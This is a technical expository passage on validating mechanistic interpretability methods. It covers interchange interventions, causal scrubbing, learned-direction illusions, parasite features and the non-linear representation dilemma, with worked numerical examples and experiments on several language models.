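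The low scores for the other two algorithms are less informative. Wu and colleagues searched one token's vector at a time and, apart from one control token, only from the first digit of the amount onwards. The prompt states the limits earlier, and Alpaca must represent them somewhere to answer. A score of 0.72 shows only that the search did not find both limits together in one of those later vectors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a structure with their method does not prove it is absent.

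Even the two-limit algorithm wrongly predicted the result of about one swap in seven. Some disagreement is inevitable, because the algorithm describes how to do the task correctly and Alpaca makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest modelling the mistakes too. The IIA was still 0.71 on prompts that Alpaca got wrong, which they take as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

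### What attribution and probing contribute

Two small networks from the 2021 paper show what an interchange intervention adds to the older methods. The first adds three numbers and has a unit from which a probe can recover $x+y$, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. Replacing the unit's value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 9) leaves the output at 6, whereas algorithm A predicts 12, so the test correctly rejects the claim that the network uses the unit to compute the sum.

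The second network adds four numbers, with one unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units equal 7, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each a score of 7. Swaps with the source input (8, 4, 5, 2) distinguish the units, because swapping the first raises the output from 14 to 19, while swapping the second leaves it at 14. Geiger and colleagues don't regard the equal scores as an error. The two units do contribute equally, and a single score can't also show which inputs each one combines.

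They made the same comparison on a BERT model trained for a harder inference task, with sentences such as "every silly professor sells not every book". BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on this task, and a BiLSTM reached 46.3%. The algorithm works out the relation between matching phrases and combines these relations into an answer. To keep the test from being too easy to pass, the analysis required at least some swaps that should change the answer.

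For the relation between the two object phrases, probes did well at nearly every location in BERT, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Integrated gradients agreed better with the swaps, since the locations where swaps worked also had high attribution scores. Attribution was therefore a reasonable guide to where to look, though it could not identify what BERT stored there. In its explanation of the framework, Stanford AI Lab suggests using probes and attribution to choose which alignments to test when there are too many to try.

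*Causal Abstraction* describes many existing methods as special cases of the framework, each with a very simple algorithm. For LIME, the algorithm has only an input and an output. For ablation, it has one more variable, which records whether the researcher has removed a given part of the network. Ablation can show that the network uses that part, but not how. A linear probe supplies a set of directions that researchers can test by swapping.

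Integrated gradients can reproduce the result of an interchange intervention if the baseline is the activation from the source. In the network that adds four numbers, the first unit is 7 in the base and 12 in the source, so its score is $7-12=-5$. Subtracting this score from the original output gives $14-(-5)=19$, the output after the swap. This follows from completeness, but rerunning the network once gives the same number with less computation.

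Describing these methods in one framework makes their claims easier to compare, but it doesn't make their evidence equally strong. LIME, for example, fits the framework but doesn't test anything inside the network.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed a related test called causal scrubbing. It also starts from an algorithm and a proposal about which parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's variables. It then replaces activations in ways that should leave the network's performance intact, rather than change the output in a predicted way. Each part that stands for a variable receives its activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value. Parts that the proposal treats as irrelevant receive activations from inputs chosen entirely at random. The procedure does this for every connection in the network, working backwards from the output.

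Suppose a network runs algorithm A on (1, 2, 3), with one unit for $x+y$ and one for $z$. Scrubbing might take the first unit's value from (0, 3, 7), where $x+y$ is also 3, and the second unit's value from (8, 8, 3), where $z$ is also 3. The output is still 6. If the first unit stored $y+z$ instead, its value would change from 5 to 10, and the output would usually be wrong.

*Causal Abstraction* points out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to draw from and never intervenes on it. The two tests can therefore give opposite results, as in these two constructed cases.

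| Network and proposed algorithm | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Units $a$ and $b$ both copy the input $x$, and the output is $\min(a,b)$. The proposal is $\max(a,b)$. | Reject it: when $x=0$, setting $a$ to 1 gives 0, but the proposal predicts 1 | Accepts it: every replacement keeps $a$ and $b$ equal, so the output stays correct |
| One unit stores $x+y$, another stores $z$, and the output is their sum. The proposal locates $x+y$ but not $z$. | Accept it: the unit for $z$ runs as usual during the swap | Rejects it: the unit for $z$ receives a random value, so the output is usually wrong |

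Interchange interventions are better than causal scrubbing for testing how a network would respond to values that never occur together in ordinary runs. They also suit hypotheses that explain only part of the computation, such as the claim that Alpaca checks the lower limit. A researcher who claims to have found every part that matters should also use scrubbing, because it exposes parts that the explanation has left out.

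## Learned directions that change the answer without being what the model uses

An interchange intervention can produce the output that an algorithm predicts even if the network never uses the swapped activations the way the algorithm describes. This is most likely when a method such as DAS learns which directions to swap.

### Two idle units that change the output together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$. It has three hidden units:

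$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ also holds the input, but it has no connection to the output. Unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Swapping $h_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does swapping $h_2$ alone, which replaces 0 with 0. We can also swap along the diagonal between them, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The position along $v$ is $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$, which is $1/\sqrt2$ for the base and $5/\sqrt2$ for the source. The swap therefore adds $4/\sqrt2$ times $v$, or $(2,2,0)$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each increase by half the difference between the inputs. The new activation is $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\times2+1=5$, the same as after swapping $h_3$, so an interchange test would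 give the diagonal a perfect score.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 read this. The MLP of layer 8 lies between them, but it contributed little to the task in earlier experiments. Its 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later in the model.

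They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations along each direction between sentences with the two names in opposite order. The table shows how much each swap lowered the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
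|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that it does not read | 0% | 13.9% |

The learned direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect disappears when the part that nothing reads is removed. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. For the residual stream, "the next step" means the queries of the name movers, and the learned direction there keeps nearly all of its effect when the part those queries don't read is removed. It also lies close to the direction that most changes which name the name movers attend to (cosine similarity 0.78).

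Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned. They expect to find such a direction in any MLP layer between a component that writes a feature and a later one that reads it.

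They found similar directions for facts, such as one that changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an edit made with the ROME method has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. That intervention almost completely fails without the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. An edit can thus succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts editing success.

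### Whether using such a direction is an error

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion, partly because it depends on a component that cannot affect the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that using such a component is not an error in itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain this reply in *Parasite Features*: a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore.

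For example, suppose two units both copy $x$ and the output depends on only one of them. The network represents $x$ along the diagonal between the units, and swapping along that diagonal is a good way to change $x$, even though half of the change has no effect. The reply is right about such cases, but swapping only the unit that the output depends on would work just as well. When only the part that affects the output is swapped, the direction in GPT-2's residual stream still works, while the one in the MLP loses most of its effect.

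Makelov and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that the MLP may contain two signals that cancel. In the small network, let $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_1-h_2$, so the output is $p-q+h_3$. On every input, $p$ and $q$ both equal $x$, so they cancel. The swap along the diagonal changes $p$ to 5 and leaves $q$ at 1, which gives $5-1+1=5$. This description, in which $x$ reaches the output by three routes, is as accurate as the one with two idle units.

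Wu and colleagues are more willing to accept such hidden structure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes their view that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues find it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, especially since random weights produce the same effect. But they concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the word "illusion" is harder to defend if researchers may freely mix activations from different components when choosing variables.

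The MLP direction is a cause of the output by Woodward's minimal requirement. The dispute is about whether the model uses this direction to pass on the order of the names. The best evidence is the swap of the whole MLP activation. If the layer passed on the order, the swap should have moved the answer towards the other name, but it didn't. Two cancelling signals would also explain this result, but signals that always cancel have no combined effect on the answers the model normally gives.

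### Gender that appears to control the verb

Sutter and colleagues argue that the dormant pathway is a special case of a wider problem. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But an alignment map can tie this neuron to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the aligned value from a sentence about a woman into "The man next to the counter" would then produce "are", so the test would support an absurd algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs.

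A discriminative direction separates inputs by a feature, so that every activation with the feature lies above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along it and every activation without the feature lies below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$. A steering direction controls the output, which is of one kind when the activation's value along that direction is above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and of another kind when it is below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction that is causally independent of the discriminative one.

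Sutter and colleagues don't fully formalize "causally independent". They consider either of two signs sufficient: the directions concern unrelated things, such as gender and verb number, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary on the steering direction. The model can still use both directions. It may use the gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the verb-number direction all the time.

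Whether a map can build such a link depends on how much it can stretch the activations. Suppose the first coordinate records gender and the second controls verb number, with negative values for singular. With singular subjects, sentences about a man are at $(-1,-3)$ and sentences about a woman are at $(1,-3)$. A rotation, which is what DAS normally learns, reads and writes along the same direction. If we replace the diagonal component of a "man" sentence with that of a "woman" sentence, each coordinate moves by 1, half the distance between the two groups. The result is $(0,-2)$, and the verb stays singular because the second coordinate is still negative.

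A general linear map can read along one direction $r$ and write along another direction $w$, as long as $r\cdot w=1$:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+\big[r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big]\,w$$

With $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,2)$, the same swap gives $(-1,-3)+2\,(1,2)=(1,1)$, and the verb becomes plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can build this link if inputs with the same feature value lie close enough together on the discriminative direction, compared with their distance from the steering threshold. Their theorem for rotations has stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify anything. One condition is that $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ must exceed the sum of $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and the largest activation value on the steering direction. This condition fails in the example, where the gender values are 1 from zero and the number values are 3 from zero.

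Both theorems also assume, without listing it, that the network already solves the task. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so perfect agreement with an algorithm requires the network to give the algorithm's answers without any intervention. A model that adds correctly meets this requirement, but no competent model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In the agreement experiment, swaps between subjects of the same gender only had to leave the verb unchanged.

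### Agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues experimented with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swaps one of them. In Pythia-1B, this gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb, more than a rotation alone did.

Rotations have the same problem in two other models. The score is the shift in log odds towards the verb form that the swap should produce, so a score of 2.5 means that the odds of that form over the other rose about 12-fold. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map scored 2.83 and a rotation scored 2.03. In GPT-2 medium, the more flexible map scored 2.46 and a rotation 2.53, so the extra flexibility did not help. For comparison, the more flexible map scored 4.3 on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B.

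The parasite feature for gender would not mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. The addition task is more worrying because its proposed algorithm is plausible. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark suggests that a model adding 27 and 64 stores whether the ones digits produce a carry. If so, replacing this value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but rotations cannot locate the carry in the model, while the more flexible map appears to.

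Sutter and colleagues tested this result by moving prompts to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recording how the output changed. With genuine number agreement, sentences with plural subjects were already in the region where the model produces plural verbs. With the carry, the two groups of sums were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. The gender map had the same pattern.

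A map could also use the same carry information to raise or lower the sum by any $n$ from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each $n$. Carrying a digit never changes a sum by 7, for example, so these links between the carry information and the answer are artificial, and the link to 10 probably is too.

Their ablation is weaker evidence. Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The small drop suggests that addition doesn't depend on these dimensions, but Sutter and colleagues note that self-repair could hide a larger role. They also note that the model may store the carry in a non-linear form, so the experiment counts only against this particular alignment, and the model may still use a carry.

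### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, swapping one direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than swapping all of it, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations and $w$ is the gradient of the output, attribution patching estimates the effect of patching the whole activation as $w\cdot\Delta$. To the same first-order approximation, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

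$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

These effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$ over a full set of perpendicular directions. The effect from some of the directions can therefore be larger than the total only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

Their example has $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, so patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between the two vectors is about $(0.92,\,0.38)$. Swapping along it changes the output by $1.31\times0.92=1.21$, and the perpendicular direction contributes −0.21. The halfway swap has a larger effect than patching the whole activation because it also raises the second coordinate by 0.35, which the input never changes but the output depends on. Setting $w$ to $(0,1)$ gives the dormant pathway again, because patching the whole activation then has no effect, while a swap along the diagonal still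 changes the output by 0.5.

When the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$ is below 90 degrees, the largest effect of a single direction is $\tfrac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole of $\Delta$. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

DAS tends to find these directions because its usual cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding confidence in the new answer, even beyond the confidence the model itself would have. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect. They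 then kept the same starting directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error whose target is the effect of replacing the input. DAS now ended a median of 3% away from that target, so the excess comes largely from the training objective.

Earlier in the network, DAS had a reliably larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of model, task, layer and place in the sentence that were compared. Holding attention patterns fixed removed 58% of this excess, so much of it came from changes in what later heads attend to. A squared-error loss that targeted the effect of replacing the entire input still overshot, because one activation normally carries only part of that effect. When the loss instead targeted the measured effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, the excess mostly disappeared.

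These results change how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change a model's choice of word in 29 linguistic tasks. DAS comes first, with a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of patching the whole activation, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code confuses the token positions of base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this and retrained DAS at five model sizes, it still came first on all 19.

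CausalGym's own control gives little support for the idea that DAS scores higher because it isolates linguistic features better. The benchmark measures selectivity by subtracting a method's score on a task with arbitrary labels from its score on the original task. By this measure, DAS did better than patching the whole activation on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

### A check to report beside a learned effect

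Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Because two places may work only together, also measure what this patch adds when another part of the sentence is patched at the same layer, and keep the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this figure. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
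3. If patching the whole activation has no reliable positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention patterns held fixed. The whole check requires at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no gradients.

The table shows the check for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to judge a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the whole input.

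| Place | Learned direction | Whole activation | Ratio | Share of learned effect removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

A map of the learned effects alone would make "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but patching the whole activations gives the opposite order.

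The check tests only the size of a direction's effect, so it can't establish whether the model uses that direction. In the network with two idle units, the diagonal passes because it has the same effect as the whole activation. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream fails because its effect is larger than the whole activation's, although Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the name movers read it.

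The check should expose the link between gender and verb number. Replacing the whole activation at "man" with the one from "woman" should leave the verb singular, so the effect would be close to zero. The check doesn't work for the carry, because patching the whole activation from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 just before the output would give 29, the answer to 18 + 11, instead of 81. The comparison is fair only when the expected answer is the source input's answer.

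### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention activates a dormant pathway by putting the network into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such states are and when they matter. Swapping even a single coordinate between two activations can create them. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Every such swap stays inside the region that the activations fill only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. The paper found that DAS, adding the difference between two averages, and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction all moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

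Some of these shifts are harmless. The change may have no effect on the next layer, or the output may depend only on a value's sign when the swap changes only its size. Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead someone studying a layer in between.

The study's harmful example uses a network with four inputs and three ReLU units, which predicts class A if the units add up to more than zero. To change a prediction from class B to class A, the researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activations.

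| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds both times, but in the first B example it works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the class would conclude that the edit had reproduced the way the network recognises A.

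The study suggests moving an edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, and the study takes this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. But for both edited examples, the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A activations. That midpoint has a total of 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. The test therefore also rejects the second edited example, which worked through unit 1 just as a natural A example does. The study also mentions checking which units are active, and this check does distinguish the two edited examples.

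An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal contributes to a third class, C. After the edit, the network assigns the first B example to A when the signal is 0.5 but to C when it is 0.9, although it assigns no unedited example to C at either level. Testing an intervention in every context is infeasible, so the study recommends trying it in several and reporting how far it moves the activations.

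As a remedy, the study adds a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. For each swap, this loss averages natural activations that have the variable values the swapped activation should have, and penalises the swapped activation's distance from that average. In Wu and colleagues' price-limit experiment with Alpaca, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

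On artificial data with ten classes, training with only a version of this penalty reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 0.99. The learned directions also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. This better transfer is a practical reason to keep activations in their normal range, though so far the evidence for it comes only from simple artificial tasks.

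The penalty lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but can't exclude it. Sutter and colleagues point out that a parasite feature may produce an activation that the model does normally produce, but only for other inputs. For example, a swap from "woman" into "man" could produce an activation typical of plural subjects. The penalty might still help here, because it would compare the result with ordinary sentences about one woman. Those have singular verbs, so the penalty would discourage the plural verb that the rest of the training rewards.

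## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

Parasite features can arise even when the alignment map is linear. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and a nonlinear one might find variables that a network stores nonlinearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any bijection (a one-to-one function with an exact inverse), then under fairly weak assumptions every network passes the test for every algorithm that solves its task, so passing is not evidence that the network uses any particular one.

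### The assumptions and the construction

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
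5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding. In theory, a language model may be unable to produce certain tokens, but earlier work suggests this rarely happens in practice.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network holds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three units and outputs their sum. The proposed algorithm stores the product $w=xy$ and then outputs $w+(x+y+z-xy)$. The algorithm gives the right sum for every input, although the network never multiplies anything.

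The map turns the activations for (1, 2, 3) into (123, 123, 123) and the activations for (4, 5, 9) into (459, 459, 459). Each new coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read the product from the first coordinate alone.

Copying the first coordinate from the second input into the first gives (459, 123, 123). No input produces this combination, so we may choose which activations the map turns it back into, as long as no other combination uses them. The algorithm predicts $20+(6-2)=24$, so we pick activations that add up to 24 and that no input produces, such as (10.5, 10.5, 3). The network adds them and outputs 24. Doing the same for every other swap gives the algorithm an IIA of 100%.

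The general proof follows the same steps. The inputs are countable, so the combinations that swaps produce are countable too. Uncountably many unused activations lead to each answer, so there are always enough for the map to use.

Whoever builds such a map must first work out the algorithm's answer to every swap. In the example, the map multiplies and the network only adds the numbers it receives. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

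### Maps that training can find

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of map, rotations and reversible neural networks. The reversible networks are more flexible because they can bend the activation space, but they still have an exact inverse.

In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. The algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. Of the four Pythia models tested, which had 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But with the flexible map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The flexible map also aligned the algorithm with the trained versions of the two smallest models, though less accurately.

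These models violate the assumption that the network solves the task. They can still pass the test because it swaps activations between sentences, and the map can turn almost any resulting combination into activations that produce the right name.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. A flexible map with eight layers had an IIA near 100% throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

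In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to run a known algorithm. The task was to compute "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", where each letter is true if two vectors are equal. This is logically the same as "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)", but the two formulas have different intermediate values. The table gives the approximate IIA at the second layer.

| Network trained to run | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Flexible map |
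|---|---|---|---|
| ($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$) | The same | 1 | 1 |
| ($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$) | $b$ and ($a$ or $c$) | 0.75 | 1 |
| $b$ and ($a$ or $c$) | The same | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ and ($a$ or $c$) | ($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$) | 0.65 | 1 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the flexible map matched both algorithms to each network. But training had placed the intermediate values in particular neurons, so a rotation was bound to find them. The result doesn't show how well rotations would work on a network that had developed its own encoding.

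The flexible map failed with one algorithm, which judges whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal and stores the first vector itself. IIA stayed at chance, around 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%. The map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

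A linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but a map flexible enough to find them can also match the network to algorithms it doesn't run. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Rocks that compute

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A while a rock warms in the sun. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its first and third states "A" and its second "B", and the rock then goes through the automaton's states in the right order. If that is enough to implement the automaton, the claim that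 a brain runs a certain computation is trivial. John Searle made a related argument.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. He had set out such an account in *On implementing a computation* (1994), which requires the causal structure of the system to mirror the formal structure of the computation. Labelling one sequence of the rock's states is then not enough, because the rock would also have to make the right transitions from states it was never in. Chalmers also replaced the automaton's single state with a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

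Not everyone thought this settled the matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker claim, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton passes through in one run. Shagrir argues that even on theories like Chalmers's, one system can implement several complex automata at once.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the theorem about neural networks as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. A network with a suitable map responds correctly to every swap, so it meets the causal requirement that the rock fails to meet. Requiring separate parts doesn't rule the network out either, because the map redefines what the parts are. In the example with three digits, the "part" that holds the product is a coordinate computed from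 all three units.

### What counts as implementing an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues first translate a system into new variables without losing information. They say the system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated system. This definition depends on which translations are allowed, which might be only rotations or all bijections.

They illustrate the choice with a circuit that takes two pairs of binary inputs and checks whether the pairs both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm computes $B_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $B_2$ (whether the second does), then compares them. A rival circuit computes $D_1$, which is the same as $B_1$, and $D_2$, which is the final answer. A translation recovers the obvious algorithm from the rival circuit, because $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal.

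However, intervening on the rival circuit is awkward. To set $B_1$ to 0 while leaving $B_2$ alone, an experimenter has to set $D_1$ to 0 and rewire $D_2$ so that it indicates whether the second pair is mismatched. Many people would deny that this circuit runs the obvious algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that it does, in a minimal sense, because the translation gives complete control over the algorithm's variables.

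Claims about what a network represents need more than this. Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements, illustrated here by a part that represents whether two faces have the same expression:

- **Information:** the part's state carries information about whether the expressions match.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the part can be wrong, for example by registering a mismatch when both faces are smiling.

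Misrepresentation is hard to reconcile with a search for the best-fitting algorithm. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the relevant part of the network has represented the pair correctly. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well.

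Geiger and colleagues conclude that a claim that a system implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also let us predict behaviour in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the obvious algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A map between system and algorithm that is tailored to the known inputs doesn't support such a prediction.

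This separates two questions that are easy to confuse, but it means that a high IIA from an unrestricted map has little value, because it supports a claim that is true of every network meeting the theorem's assumptions. Geiger and colleagues also somewhat overstate how hard these maps are to learn. They write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This was true for the algorithm that stores the first vector, but not for most of the others.

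### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass the usual tests even when the maps are simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained networks so small that a computer could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. Each candidate described the network as a set of logic gates and matched ranges of neuron activations to the values 0 and 1.

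The team first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates on average, for a total of 45,543. The team then started from algorithms, testing "($A$ or $B$) and not ($A$ and $B$)" and "($A$ and not $B$) or ($B$ and not $A$)". Both had an IIA of 100%, with a combined total of 159 different alignments to the network.

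As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

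The last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The study counts the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a redundant network can contain both copies. The more serious result is that two different algorithms both passed, because researchers who tested only one would have reported it as the algorithm the network runs.

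The study leaves open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Those who want a single explanation could require it to account for every state of the network, and could give a reason for any component left out. Choosing the simplest candidate is less promising, because it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

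A unique explanation seems unnecessary as long as the surviving explanations lead to the same predictions about whatever someone wants to predict. The two XOR algorithms give the same output for every input, but they could lead to different predictions about how the network would change with further training. Geiger and colleagues list such changes among the things a good explanation should help predict.

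Another option is to test whether two models share an explanation without identifying it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each model by changing components that its circuit doesn't need. If the two models share an explanation, variants of one should be about as similar to the other model as to the model they were made from. On the name task, the resulting score (at most 1) averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the method measures similarity using linear maps and needs a circuit to start from, so the problem of choosing a circuit remains.

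### Ways to restrict the choice

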